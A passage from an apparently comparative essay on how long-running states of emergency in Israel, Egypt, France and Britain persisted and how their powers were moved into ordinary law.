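The Knesset also replaced the 1969 law on emergency searches with an ordinary statute in 2005, and the regulations on controlling ships with two new shipping laws, in 2005 and 2008. These examples show that laws could be separated from the emergency. Doing so usually required deciding which powers the state needed in normal times and then drafting a bill.

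Security laws took longer. In May 2011 the Justice Ministry reported that a counter-terrorism bill was at an early stage. The Knesset passed it in 2016 as the Counter-Terrorism Law. The law repealed the Prevention of Terrorism Ordinance of 1948 and placed the main offences and powers against terrorist organisations in permanent legislation, but it left the 1979 detention law in place. At the December 2024 renewal, JNS still listed detention without trial among the measures that the emergency made lawful.

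It is uncertain how many laws still depend on the emergency. The figure of 69 covered only orders under the commodities law. Maki, the website of Israel's Communist Party, reported that the emergency still included hundreds of orders, on civil and economic matters as well as security. The report is undated, but it comes from the years when Zehava Gal-On led the left-wing party Meretz, so no earlier than 2012. The Communist Party opposes the emergency and did not itemise the orders, so its figure is only a rough indication. Members of the governing coalition were also concerned. The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset extends 65-year-long national state of emergency* reported that Yuli Edelstein, then the Knesset's speaker, called on the government to make the emergency less pervasive, but the Knesset still extended it.

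### Renewal in a nearly empty chamber

The Knesset has to vote on renewing the emergency after a joint committee has examined the government's request. This procedure looks stricter than the American one, but few members attend the vote. When the Knesset renewed the emergency in May 2024, during the war in Gaza, 20 of its 120 members were present and the motion passed 13 to 7, according to The Jewish Press (2024). In December 2024 the vote was 29 to 7, with two abstentions and 82 members absent.

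The December majority was less than a quarter of the Knesset, and the one in May was about a ninth. With the country at war, many absent members probably regarded the result as certain, so the low turnout does not prove that they opposed the emergency or had failed to think about it. But the yearly vote exists to make the legislature reconsider the emergency, and the legislature can do little of that when two-thirds of its members stay away.

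The Knesset has sometimes chosen a shorter term. The committee decision that Maki described was for three months, and the renewal of May 2024 lasted about half a year. Shorter terms require the Knesset to vote again sooner, but the emergency continued after those votes too.

The December 2024 renewal ran until December 16, 2025, according to The Times of Israel's *Knesset votes to extend state of emergency for another year*. Since no declaration may last longer than a year, the Knesset must have renewed it again before the most recent extension, in November 2026. A newly elected Knesset approved that extension within days of choosing a speaker, according to JNS's *Knesset votes to extend longstanding state of emergency* (2026). The emergency therefore continued without a break after the election.

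### The home-front emergency of 2026

Israel has spent much of 2026 under a second, separate emergency. On February 28, when a war with Iran began, Defense Minister Israel Katz declared a nationwide "special situation on the home front". The declaration rests on a 1951 civil defence law, which requires a high likelihood of an attack on civilians. It allows the army's Home Front Command to close schools, ban gatherings, control businesses and transport, and order people to stay near shelters. Breaking the command's orders is a crime, as IsraelInfo's *Правительство продлило «особое положение в тылу» на день выборов* explained.

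The authorities used these powers heavily in the spring. JNS's *Israel extends state of emergency beyond Passover* described limits on schools, workplaces and outdoor gatherings of more than 50 people while Iranian missiles were hitting Israeli towns. A Knesset committee then extended the declaration to April 14. Ceasefires were in place by late July, but the Defense Ministry still asked for another extension. It cited continued uncertainty about Iran and Lebanon and a high likelihood of attack, according to Walla's *קיימת סבירות גבוהה שתתרחש התקפה* (2026).

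The government gave the same reason in October, when no restrictions were in effect. Eichner (2026) reported in *‘High likelihood of attack’* that Katz wanted to extend the declaration from October 20 to November 3, past the October 27 election. The ministry's legal adviser, Mor Yamin-Bartal, found no legal obstacle but acknowledged that repeatedly extending an emergency in force since February could raise legal difficulties. The ministers approved the extension in a telephone vote, and the Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee later approved another, to December 1, according to Walla's *ועדת החוץ והביטחון אישרה להאריך את המצב המיוחד בעורף עד 1 בדצמבר*.

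There is a fair case for keeping such a declaration in force during a lull, because missiles from Iran can arrive within minutes of a warning and an order to close schools is more useful if it is binding at once. The declaration also has better controls than the national emergency. Its terms are often only about two weeks, a committee has to approve them, and the government must say that an attack on civilians is likely. But a ministry can keep describing an attack by a hostile neighbour as likely for a very long time, and by December the short terms had added up to nine months.

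### How much the danger explains

The best argument for Israel's national emergency is that the danger is real. The country has fought repeated wars since 1948. In October 2023 Hamas led an attack that killed about 1,200 people, and conflicts with Hezbollah and Iran followed. This history makes it hard to dismiss the emergency as a pretext. JNS cited the Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre critical of the government, as saying that all the emergency orders of 2024 concerned the war.

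But the declaration has stayed the same even as the danger has varied a great deal. It was in force in 1999, during what the court called a time of relative calm, and in 2024, during a war on several fronts. In 2020 the government used it to track mobile phones to slow the spread of COVID-19, which was a genuine emergency but not the one for which Israel had made the declaration. Through the 1990s governments also used emergency regulations on labour and economic matters. Because the declaration covers all of these periods, it indicates very little about how much danger the country is in. When war began in 2026, Israel needed a different declaration to activate its civil defence rules.

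Ending the national emergency also would not leave the government helpless in a new war. Section 38 would let it declare another immediately if the Knesset could not meet in time, with a week to win the support of 61 members. After an attack like that of October 2023, a government would almost certainly get those votes. Between wars, Israel would lose the standing power to make emergency regulations and any laws that depend on the emergency and had not been replaced. Losing the standing power would matter little, for the same reason that a standing emergency adds little to an American president's power. The state told the court that losing the laws would be dangerous.

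Even regulations clearly linked to the war tend to outlast their original terms. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Чрезвычайные нормы содержания террористов под стражей продлены до января 2027 года* (2026), the Knesset voted in July 2026 to extend wartime emergency rules on the detention of suspected terrorists until January 2027, more than three years after the war began. A Knesset record from the same year lists a bill to extend the regulations on when security detainees may meet a lawyer, which was already the seventh amendment. By then parliament had had plenty of time to replace the regulations with ordinary laws.

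The danger therefore justifies some emergency powers during some periods, but not making the law on youth labour or commodities depend on a state of emergency. By the end of the case nobody was defending that arrangement, and replacing those laws would not make Israel less secure.

The detention law presents a harder choice. As long as it depends on the emergency, every government has a reason to renew the emergency. If the Knesset rewrote it as ordinary law, the emergency could end, but the power to hold people without trial would be available in peacetime. The Knesset faced a similar choice over a 2024 law, aimed mainly at the Qatari network Al Jazeera, that let the authorities ban foreign broadcasters. The law originally applied only during the emergency declared at the start of the Gaza war. On December 1, 2025, the Knesset voted to end that emergency. Later that month it extended the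 broadcasting law to 2027, according to The Times of Israel's *Knesset extends authorities’ power to ban broadcasts deemed harmful to security*.

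## Emergency as a routine tool of rule: Egypt from 1981 to 2012 and after

In May 2010 Egypt's parliament extended a state of emergency that had already lasted more than twenty-eight years. An Egyptian embassy defended the decision in a fact sheet, pointing out that Israel had been under an emergency since 1948 and also citing Syria, Algeria, Pakistan and Türkiye, according to Al-Bab's *Egypt prolongs state of emergency* (2010).

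Egypt's state of emergency was comparable to Israel's in length, but Egyptian governments used theirs to govern day to day, while Israel's kept theirs in force largely to preserve the laws that depended on it. In Egypt, the police detained people and ministers issued orders under emergency powers, and prosecutors sent cases to special emergency courts. Many of the people affected had nothing to do with the danger that had justified the declaration.

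### From British martial law to Law 162

Egypt's emergency rule began under British occupation. When Britain went to war with the Ottoman Empire in 1914, it declared martial law in Egypt and made the commander of its forces there a "military governor" whose edicts had the force of law (Brown, 2017, *Egypt Is in a State of Emergency*). Egypt's own government declared martial law in 1939, when Britain asked it to support the war against the Axis. Later governments declared it again during the 1948 war with Israel and after rioters burned much of central Cairo in January 1952. The army officers who seized power that July kept the system and added to it.

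In 1958, under President Gamal Abdel Nasser, Law 162 replaced the term "martial law" with "state of emergency". Brown suggests that the name changed because the special powers had become a continuing condition of government rather than a wartime measure. Law 162 remains Egypt's emergency law.

Nasser declared an emergency in 1956, when Britain, France and Israel invaded over the Suez Canal. He lifted it in 1964 and declared another in 1967, the year Israel defeated Egypt. His successor, Anwar Sadat, ended that one on 15 May 1980, according to Sherif Mohy El Deen's (2017) chronology for the Arab Reform Initiative, a research network.

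The break lasted less than seventeen months and hardly restored normal law. In 1980 parliament created the State Security Courts, permanent special courts that could try political cases even without an emergency. In September 1981 Sadat ordered the arrest of more than 1,500 critics, including Islamists, secular politicians and journalists. On 6 October Islamist soldiers shot him dead at a military parade, and within hours the acting president, Sufi Abu Taleb, declared a new emergency. Hosni Mubarak took office a week later and kept the emergency in force until his presidency ended in February 2011.

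### What the 1958 law allowed

Law 162 lets the president declare an emergency when war, internal disturbances, a natural disaster or an epidemic threatens security or public order. Under Mubarak, the president or an official acting for him could then order arrests and searches without following the code of criminal procedure. Either could also restrict movement and public meetings, read private mail, censor or close newspapers, seize property and clear whole districts.

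Detention under the law required no criminal charge. JURIST's *Egypt extends emergency law as crackdown on protesters continues* (2006) described renewable 45-day detention periods, and Human Rights Watch noted that the Interior Ministry could renew them on its own authority. Detainees could ask a State Security Court to release them.

The law also provided for State Security Emergency Courts, which were separate from the permanent courts of 1980. The executive chose which ordinary crimes they would try. Legal Agenda, a legal research organisation based in Beirut, explains that no higher court could hear an appeal from their verdicts, but that the president had to approve each verdict and could order a retrial. The president could therefore set aside an acquittal.

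To renew the emergency, the president issued a decree and parliament voted on it. Extensions lasted three years by the 1990s and two years from 2006. In May 2008, 305 of parliament's 454 members approved Mubarak's decree a day after receiving it (Los Angeles Times, 2008). Turnout was far higher than in the Knesset, but the review was no more demanding. Mubarak's National Democratic Party controlled parliament throughout his rule, so he never risked losing the vote.

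### Whom the government used it against

Militant Islamists were the first targets and remained the most numerous. In the 1990s, when the Islamic Group and al-Jihad were carrying out attacks, the government detained thousands of Islamists under the emergency law, according to a January 2010 American embassy cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate*. The security forces also detained groups of Bedouin in Sinai while investigating bombings there between 2004 and 2006.

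The government also used exceptional courts against the Muslim Brotherhood, the largest opposition movement, which had given up violence in Egypt decades earlier. In November 1995, days before a parliamentary election, a military court sentenced 54 Brotherhood members to prison, including some who had planned to stand. In April 2008, a week after local elections, another military court convicted 25 of the 40 members and associates on trial.

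These prosecutions relied on the 1966 code of military justice, which let the president send civilians to military courts for ordinary crimes. Like the dependent laws found in Israel, this provision applied only during a state of emergency. Between 1992 and 2000, military courts tried 1,033 civilians and sentenced 92 of them to death, about one in eleven.

Liberal critics were also at risk. In 2000 the police arrested Saad Eddin Ibrahim, a sociologist whose research centre had monitored elections. Prosecutors charged him with, among other things, accepting European Union money without the permission required by a 1992 military order. The government had issued the order under its emergency powers after an earthquake, when Islamist charities were competing with the state to provide relief. A State Security Court sentenced Ibrahim to seven years in 2001. Because this was one of the permanent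 courts, he could appeal, and the Court of Cassation, Egypt's highest ordinary court of appeal, overturned his conviction twice before acquitting him in March 2003.

The emergency courts also tried people who had no political role. In May 2001 the police raided a floating nightclub on the Nile, and the government put 52 men on trial, most of them for "debauchery", the charge that Egyptian prosecutors use against gay men. The offence was a misdemeanour with no connection to national security, but the case went to an emergency court, which convicted 23 of the men and acquitted 29. The president's office then upheld two convictions and annulled the other 50 verdicts, so the men whom the court had acquitted had to stand trial again in an ordinary court.

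Egypt's emergency was extreme on all three of Reza's dimensions (duration, scope and targets). Its targets were broad because emergency procedure was quicker than ordinary procedure and more likely to produce the result officials wanted, so they had little reason to reserve it for terrorism.

### How many people Egypt held without trial

The government never published the number of people it was holding under the emergency law. Van Esveld (2008) put the number in long-term detention without charge or trial at about 5,000. The embassy's contacts estimated in early 2010 that 4,000 to 5,000 of the Islamists detained in the 1990s were still in prison. That June, Egyptian lawyers and human rights groups gave a range of 5,000 to 10,000, according to Human Rights Watch (2010), which added that some people had been held for more than a decade.

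The same small group of lawyers and activists probably supplied most of these estimates, so they are not fully independent, and the true figure could be well outside their range. But all of them indicate that Egypt still held thousands of people without trial more than ten years after the insurgency of the 1990s ended.

### The reasons for renewal

Egypt faced real danger when Mubarak took office in 1981. Islamists had just assassinated President Sadat, and others attacked the police in the southern city of Asyut two days later. From 1992 to 1997, the Islamic Group and al-Jihad fought an insurgency that killed more than a thousand people, including 62 at a temple near Luxor in November 1997. A state of emergency was easy to defend in those years, though not necessarily every power the government used under it.

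The Islamic Group's imprisoned leaders had already called a ceasefire in July 1997, and the group carried out no major attacks after the Luxor attack. Parliament still extended the emergency in 2000 and 2003, before large bombings began in Sinai in October 2004.

In 2005 Mubarak promised to replace emergency rule with a law against terrorism. The following April parliament extended the emergency for two years to give the government time to draft that law, according to JURIST. Bombs had killed about twenty people in the resort of Dahab a few days earlier, so there was also a security argument. But the need for drafting time did not depend on an attack, and it would last until the government finished the bill. Parliament still had not passed an antiterrorism law when it extended the emergency in 2008 and again in 2010.

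By 2010 the official reasons for the state of emergency had become very general. The government cited a critical global political and security situation, instability in some regions, interference by regional powers and the use of drug money to fund terrorism (Watani International, 2010). Watani took "regional powers" to mean the Lebanese group Hezbollah. In late 2008 police had arrested 26 alleged members of a Hezbollah cell, 18 of them Egyptians, who were accused of planning attacks on American and Israeli ships in the Suez Canal. The plot was serious if the charges were true, but it is hard to see how a cell whose members were already in custody threatened the life of the nation.

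Scholars disagree about how much repression caused the violence that the government used to justify it. The political scientist Mohammed Hafez has argued that Islamists in Egypt turned to rebellion because the state shut them out of legal politics and then arrested militants and sympathisers with little distinction. Sadat's assassination offers some support for this, since Khalid al-Islambouli, who led the assassins, had a brother among those arrested the month before.

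The argument does not explain everything, since Al-Jihad wanted to overthrow the state in any case. Arrests and attacks also increased together in the early 1990s, so it is hard to tell which caused the other. Supporters of the state of emergency can also argue that mass detention helped defeat the insurgency, because its leaders called the ceasefire from prison.

Mohy El Deen considers the emergency a failure against terrorism, because it prevented neither the violence of the 1990s nor the Sinai bombings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without the emergency. A supporter could point out that Sadat was killed during the only break in emergency rule since 1967. There is clearer evidence that the emergency was disproportionate. Even if detention without trial helped to end the insurgency, that would not show that Egypt needed it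 for another fourteen years, or that the government needed emergency courts to try men arrested at a nightclub.

### What the courts checked

Egypt's judges reviewed detentions, and emergency courts ordered the release of many detainees, some of whom obtained several final orders in their favour. But according to Human Rights Watch (2012), the Interior Ministry routinely disregarded these orders or issued new detention orders. Judicial review therefore often made no difference in practice.

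The Supreme Constitutional Court, which can strike down legislation, avoided challenging the core emergency powers. In 1993 it confirmed that the president could send civilians to military courts. It did not rule against the power of detention until 2 June 2013, when it found the first clause of Article 3 of Law 162 unconstitutional. The case had been before the court for about twenty years, judging by the case number given by Legal Agenda. No emergency was in force by then, so the ruling had little immediate effect. Brown suggests that the court may have been bolder because an Islamist, Mohamed Morsi, was president at the time.

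In other areas the Supreme Constitutional Court was surprisingly independent. In 1987 and 1990 it found Egypt's election laws unconstitutional, and both rulings led to the dissolution of parliament. The political scientist Tamir Moustafa has argued that the exceptional courts helped make that independence possible. Mubarak's government could tolerate liberal judges in the ordinary system because it could send the cases that mattered most to other courts. The judges protected their independence by not challenging those courts.

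This convincingly explains why Mubarak left the ordinary courts alone, and some people benefited, including investors, opposition candidates and Ibrahim. But it is a weak defence of the emergency, because the ordinary courts could be liberal only as long as their rulings did not reach the people the government most wanted to punish.

### Article 179 and the limits of 2010

In March 2007 the government wrote some emergency powers into the constitution. When acting against terrorism, the authorities could now use a new Article 179 to make arrests, search homes and monitor private communications without the judge's approval that the constitution otherwise required. The article also let the president send terrorism cases to any court, including a military one. Unlike Law 162, it did not depend on a declared state of emergency, and it had no end date. According to official results, voters approved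 it along with other amendments on a turnout of about 27%.

Martin Scheinin, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, visited Egypt in April 2009. The government did not let him visit prisons, interview detainees or observe trials. His report still concluded that the emergency had become "the norm", as quoted in Daily News Egypt's *UN expert issues damning report on Egypt's counter-terrorism measures*. He warned that Article 179 and the planned terrorism law would together create a permanent legal state of emergency, and found that the authorities often used the existing law in cases unrelated to terrorism, for example against bloggers and political activists, as Fisher (2010) reported for the Inter Press Service. Egypt rejected the criticism.

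When Mubarak's government asked in May 2010 to extend the emergency law for another two years, it wrote limits into the decree for the first time. It would use the law only against terrorism and drug trafficking, and would give up the powers to monitor communications, censor the media, confiscate property and evacuate areas, according to Daily News Egypt's *Parliament approves two-year emergency law extension*.

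These limits had some effect. The authorities released at least 450 detainees afterwards, including the blogger Hany Nazeer, according to Human Rights Watch. But the government kept the powers it used most, arrest and detention. Giving up surveillance powers made little difference to it, because Article 179 already allowed surveillance without a warrant in terrorism cases.

The rule limiting detention to terrorism and drug cases was also hard to enforce, because officials did not have to show a judge any evidence that a detainee was involved in either. In December 2010 a lawyer told researchers for Amnesty International's *Time for Justice* (2011) that if officials wanted to call someone a terrorist or a drug dealer, "they say so and the person is detained".

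### How the emergency ended in 2012

The protesters who forced Mubarak from office on 11 February 2011 had made ending the state of emergency one of their main demands. The Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, a committee of generals, took power and promised to lift the emergency. Voters removed Article 179 from the constitution in a referendum in March. But in September, after a crowd broke into the Israeli embassy in Cairo, the generals widened the emergency law's scope again to cover offences such as blocking roads and spreading false rumours.

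In January 2012, the day before the uprising's first anniversary, the council's chairman announced an end to the emergency except in cases of "thuggery", a term vague enough to cover many protesters. This is why Mohy El Deen dates the end to 25 January 2012, while most accounts give 31 May, when the two-year extension of 2010 ran out without being renewed. The day before it ran out, Human Rights Watch and the rights group Alkarama knew of 188 people still detained under the emergency law, far fewer than the thousands held in 2010.

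The most visible power of Mubarak's emergency had therefore shrunk a great deal, but the generals had come to rely on trying civilians in military courts. These courts tried nearly 12,000 civilians from January to August 2011, more than eleven times as many as in the nine years from 1992 to 2000. Two weeks after the emergency expired in 2012, the Justice Ministry issued a decree giving military police and intelligence officers the power to arrest civilians. An administrative court suspended it before the end of June.

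Egypt's longest emergency ended on a date set in advance, as a sunset clause is meant to ensure. Under Mubarak, many such deadlines had passed without ending it. By 2012, however, he had fallen, an elected parliament outside his party's control was sitting, and any ruler who sought a renewal would have had to defend it to the movement that had brought Mubarak down.

### The three-month limit and its evasion

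The next nationwide emergency came in August 2013, a month after the army under General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi removed Morsi from the presidency. The security forces killed nearly a thousand people, most of them Morsi's supporters, while clearing protest camps in Cairo. The interim president, Adly Mansour, declared an emergency that lasted until November, and later that month he issued a law that let the Interior Ministry ban demonstrations.

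Article 154 of the 2014 constitution was meant to prevent another emergency like Mubarak's. A majority of parliament has to approve a declaration, which can last no more than three months. Parliament can renew it only once, for a further three months and by a two-thirds majority, so on paper an emergency can last six months at most.

Brown thinks the army and the security services accepted this limit because they lost little by it. The same constitution protected military trials of civilians, and they expected to control parliament. Sisi, by then president, first exceeded the limit in northern Sinai, where militants were killing soldiers. He declared an emergency in parts of the region in October 2014 and kept it in force for more than two and a half years.

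The nationwide evasion of the constitution's time limit began in 2017. On Palm Sunday, 9 April, bombers killed more than forty people at churches in Tanta and Alexandria, and Sisi declared an emergency across the country. Parliament approved it and renewed it in July. It expired on 10 October, as the constitution required, but Sisi declared another that took effect on 13 October. *How a State of Emergency Became Egypt's New Normal* (Brown and El-Sadany, 2017) calls this a clear violation of the constitution's spirit and arguably of its letter, because the government had evidently prepared the new emergency before the old one ended. On 8 October, for example, it had given the emergency courts new work that they could do only in a state of emergency.

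The government repeated this cycle until October 2021. Article 154 limits the length of each emergency but does not require a minimum gap between them. With a three-day break after every six months, an emergency is in force more than 98% of the time. In May 2020, during the pandemic, the government also added to the emergency law, giving the president more powers and extending the military courts' jurisdiction over civilians, according to DW's *Egypt's el-Sissi ends state of emergency*.

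Sisi's reasons for wanting the emergency are less obvious, since his government had spent years arresting thousands of people, closing organisations and banning demonstrations without one. Brown argued in 2017 that Sisi was mainly sending a message to the state's own officials, above all its judges. The Court of Cassation had been overturning many terrorism convictions, and other courts had blocked a border agreement with Saudi Arabia and struck down part of the protest law. When parliament approved the emergency in April, it also reversed parts of the 2013 ruling on detention.

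The emergency was also of practical use to the government because it brought back the emergency courts. In October 2017 the Supreme Constitutional Court ruled that ordinary courts, not military ones, should hear certain protest cases. That same month, a government decree let prosecutors send protest cases to the emergency courts, along with cases of insulting the president and breaching price controls. The government had again allowed ordinary judges to issue a liberal ruling while moving the cases to other courts.

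By 2017 many Egyptians had stopped treating an emergency as something unusual. Shortly after that year's declaration, six political parties, seven political and rights groups and 155 public figures issued a statement against a new wave of arrests. It did not mention the emergency. Mohy El Deen took the omission as a sign that the state of emergency had been normalized, since even the opposition no longer saw the declaration as the main problem.

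### The laws of late 2021

On 25 October 2021 Sisi announced on Facebook that he would not renew the emergency, because Egypt had become an "oasis of security and stability in the region" (Reuters, *Egypt's President Sisi ends state of emergency*, 2021). The decision surprised observers. The human rights strategy the government had published the month before did not list ending the emergency among its aims. The United States had recently withheld $130 million in military aid over Egypt's human rights record, but it is unclear whether this influenced him.

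Once the emergency ended, the government could no longer send new cases to the emergency courts, so defendants in those cases regained the right to appeal. But Article 19 of the emergency law lets these courts finish any case they have already received, under the same rules. Two days after Sisi's announcement, the lawyer Khaled Ali argued in court that Article 19 was unconstitutional because it denied people a fair trial after the reason for the exception had gone. The trials continued, and in December 2021 an emergency court sentenced the activist Alaa Abd el-Fattah to five years over a social media post. In July 2023, twenty-one months after the emergency ended, another sentenced the researcher Patrick Zaki to three years over an article on discrimination against Christians. Sisi pardoned Zaki the next day.

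Within a week of the announcement, parliament also approved government amendments that preserved powers similar to those of the emergency (Human Rights Watch, 2021). Article 53 of the 2015 counter-terrorism law already allowed the president to impose curfews and evacuate areas. The amendments let him delegate these powers to any official and set prison terms of three to fifteen years for defying such orders. They also raised the maximum fine for recording or broadcasting terrorism trials without permission to 300,000 pounds, then about $19,000, and made it a crime to collect information about the armed forces without the Defence Ministry's written consent.

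The clearest example of normalization was a law on protecting public facilities, under which military courts had tried thousands of civilians. Sisi issued it in 2014 for two years to protect places such as power stations, oilfields, roads and bridges. In 2016 the government extended it for five more years, to 28 October 2021. Parliament then made it permanent in the same week that the government ended the state of emergency.

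Sisi signed the amendments in November. Their official purpose was to give the authorities more flexibility against terrorism, according to *Sisi ratifies amendments to anti-terrorism laws* in Ahram Online, which is published by a state-owned newspaper group. The Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies called the result a permanent state of emergency that operated through ordinary legislation. That description is somewhat too strong, because the emergency courts received no new cases, and this was a real limit on the government. But many of the other powers survived, as emergency powers had in France and Britain after similar transfers into ordinary law, and Article 154's three-month limit did not apply to them.

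### Egypt in 2026

Sisi does not appear to have declared another nationwide emergency since 2021, and his government has continued to expand its powers through ordinary law. In early 2024 parliament replaced the facilities law with a broader one that gave soldiers powers of arrest while guarding such sites and kept the military courts' jurisdiction. *Egyptian President Issues Presidential Decree to Authorize Defence Minister Under Conscription Law* (Nawar, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sisi delegated some of his powers under the law on conscription and general mobilisation to the defence minister. He did not need a state of emergency to issue the decree.

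Egyptian authorities now use pretrial detention for many of the purposes that emergency detention served under Mubarak. Egyptian law limits it to two years even for the gravest charges, but prosecutors have often held people longer by opening a new case on similar charges, a practice that Egyptian lawyers call "rotation". The ministry's repeated detention orders under Mubarak and Sisi's successive emergencies also complied formally with time limits by restarting the period.

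A new code of criminal procedure, passed in 2025, would shorten the maximum pretrial detention to eighteen months for the gravest charges. It was due to take effect on 1 October 2026, but on 30 September parliament postponed it for a year. Its sponsor said the authorities needed more time to prepare electronic systems and databases and to train staff, according to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Dostor (2026). A member of parliament from the small Justice Party opposed the delay, and a headline in another newspaper, Al-Shorouk (2026), quoted him as calling the code a glimmer of hope for people in pretrial detention.

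## Moving emergency powers into ordinary law

Egypt moved emergency powers into ordinary law in 2021. Britain had done much the same in 2000 and France in 2017, although both had competitive elections and governments that generally obeyed the courts.

The process usually begins after an attack, when parliament accepts a severe measure because it is temporary. Police and ministries then build routines around it, such as training staff and drawing up lists of people to watch. By the time the measure is due to expire, it is part of how the state handles the danger, so letting it lapse looks like a loss of protection. Parliament then passes a permanent version, often with new safeguards.

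### France's emergency, 2015 to 2017

On 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in Paris and Saint-Denis. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law that required a vote in parliament to extend it beyond twelve days. Parliament extended it six times. When the government asked for the last extension in July 2017, it said the previous five had all had wide support, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du jeudi 06 juillet 2017* (2017), a record of the debate in the lower house. The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, after almost two years.

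The 1955 law let prefects, who represent the central government locally, order home searches without a judge's permission, and it let the interior minister put people under house arrest. Officials used the search power mostly at the beginning of the state of emergency. They had carried out 3,567 searches by late April 2016, only 140 of them since 26 February, according to the French Senate's *Bilan de l'état d'urgence* (2016). By June 2017 the total was about 4,500.

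Few of the early searches led to terrorism cases. The Sénat's breakdown of 3,023 searches lists 593 with judicial consequences: 222 for weapons offences, 206 for drugs, 156 for other offences and 9 for terrorism. That is one terrorism case for every 336 searches. The rate was much higher after 22 July 2016, the week after a truck attack killed 86 people in Nice. The Sénat's *Bilan de l'État d'urgence* for that period lists 590 searches and 25 terrorism-related cases, or one in 24. Better targeting probably explains part of the change, but the later figure may also include people accused of glorifying terrorism, a much less serious offence than planning an attack.

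Prosecutions are an incomplete measure of the searches' usefulness, because a search can disrupt a network or produce intelligence without leading to a trial. An early report from the Assemblée nationale claimed that the searches had done both. An assessment in the Revue politique et parlementaire counted 61 proceedings that followed searches, 20 of them opened by the Paris prosecutor's anti-terrorism section. It concluded that the emergency had been of some use but only complemented ordinary criminal investigations, which produced most of the results.

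The interior minister issued about 450 house arrest orders over the two years. On 30 June 2017, 62 people were still under house arrest and had been for an average of 266 days, 13 of them for more than a year, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Bilan statistique de l'état d'urgence* (2017). By December 2016, officials had also issued 540 orders banning people from certain areas, according to the same statistics, including some connected with the 2015 Paris climate conference and the 2016 protests against a labour law.

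The administrative courts, which hear challenges to government decisions, could review these measures only after officials had ordered them. In December 2015 the highest of these courts, the Conseil d'État, upheld house arrests of environmental activists during the climate conference. It reasoned that the 1955 law did not require a person to pose the same kind of threat that had led to the emergency. The court later said that emergency measures called for the strictest scrutiny, but Johnson cites an analysis of court decisions that found judges applying a lower standard to nearly half of them. Some challenges succeeded, as in June 2017, when the Conseil d'État confirmed the suspension of two house arrests.

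### The four powers that France kept

The government told parliament in September 2017 that it would end the emergency by putting some of its measures into ordinary law, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du lundi 25 septembre 2017* (2017). The resulting law, known as SILT, took effect as the emergency expired. Its first four articles adapted four emergency powers, all for the sole purpose of preventing terrorism:

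- Prefects can set up a security perimeter around a place or event, where guards may search bags and pat people down.
- Prefects can close a place of worship for up to six months if preaching or activities there incite or glorify terrorism.
- The interior minister can forbid a person to leave their town and require them to report to the police every day. These orders are called MICAS, from the French for "individual measures of administrative control and surveillance".
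- Prefects can have a home searched, but only if a judge in Paris agrees beforehand.

In *Rapport sur la mise en œuvre des articles 1er à 4*, Braun-Pivet, Ciotti and Gauvain (2020), three members of parliament who monitored the law, rejected the claim that it had simply made the emergency permanent. They argued that the new powers were narrower and better controlled. Gauvain had steered the law through the lower house, so they were hardly neutral, but the text supports them on several points. Emergency house arrest could apply to almost anyone officials considered a threat to public order. The minister can impose a MICAS only on someone who also has regular contact with people involved in terrorism, or who supports ideas that incite or glorify it. After six months the minister needs new evidence to renew one, and in 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, capped the total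 at twelve months.

Their figures also show that 22 of the 23 people placed under a MICAS in the law's first month had already been under house arrest during the emergency. Breaking an order carries up to three years in prison, so someone never convicted of terrorism can go to prison for missing an appointment at a police station.

Parliament had made the four powers experimental, with an expiry date of 31 December 2020. The pandemic delayed the promised debate, and parliament extended the trial by seven months. Braun-Pivet and colleagues recommended making the powers permanent and called the MICAS indispensable. In its bill, published by the Assemblée nationale, the government argued that the terrorist threat was still very high. The law of 30 July 2021 then repealed the expiry date a day before the powers were due to lapse. The trial did lead to one tighter limit, as prefects can now renew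 a perimeter around a fixed site only once, for no more than a month, according to the Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2021-998 du 30 juillet 2021* (2021).

### Anti-terrorism orders against protesters in 2026

For most of their history, MICAS orders targeted people suspected of Islamist extremism and, increasingly, prisoners completing their sentences. *De la normalisation de l'état d'urgence à sa routinisation ?* (2026), an empirical study of the orders, examines whether a power that had already become normal has now become routine. The ministry used the orders heavily during the 2024 Olympics, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Le gouvernement utilise la répression antiterroriste contre la contestation sociale* (2026). The digital rights group also describes the orders as an unofficial extra penalty for some people leaving prison.

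In the autumn of 2026 the ministry used the orders against left-wing protesters. Migevant-Lepine (2026) reported in *Au tribunal, le ministère de l'Intérieur n'est pas venu justifier les mesures* that the ministry issued dozens after looting and attacks on police during protests on 17 October. A MICAS normally lasts three months, but many of these lasted only 24 or 48 hours, long enough to keep someone away from a weekend's demonstrations. One law student received an order on a Sunday banning her from a demonstration held the day before. Judges dismissed many urgent challenges because the orders had expired before a hearing could take place.

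The first full hearings went badly for the ministry. It sent nobody to the Paris administrative court on 10 November. The public rapporteur there, a magistrate who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, recommended annulling three orders. A week later the Lyon court annulled another order, finding neither a particularly serious threat nor a link to terrorism, according to Lyon Mag's *Lyon : une mesure antiterroriste contre un militant annulée* (2026). That order had restricted a man for a weekend, which had ended more than two weeks before the ruling.

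These cases support both sides of the argument about SILT. The activists of 2015 lost because the emergency law set so few conditions, and the man in Lyon won because ordinary law required a link to terrorism. But he had already missed the demonstrations by the time he won, and a ministry that only wants to keep protesters off the streets for a weekend loses little if a court overrules it later.

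### Britain's temporary law of 1974

Britain took much longer to make its powers permanent. On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, almost without amendment or dissent. Officials had secretly drafted much of it the year before, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *Prevention of Terrorism Acts*. The act allowed police to hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and ministers to exclude people from Britain.

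Parliament rewrote the law in 1976, 1984 and 1989, and ministers had to have it renewed each year. The first three acts also had a final expiry date, which the 1989 act dropped. The Quill Project's *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Bill* dates the law's permanence to 1988, but yearly renewal continued after that. The *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1989 (Continuance) Order 2000* (2000) renewed powers that were by then more than a quarter of a century old.

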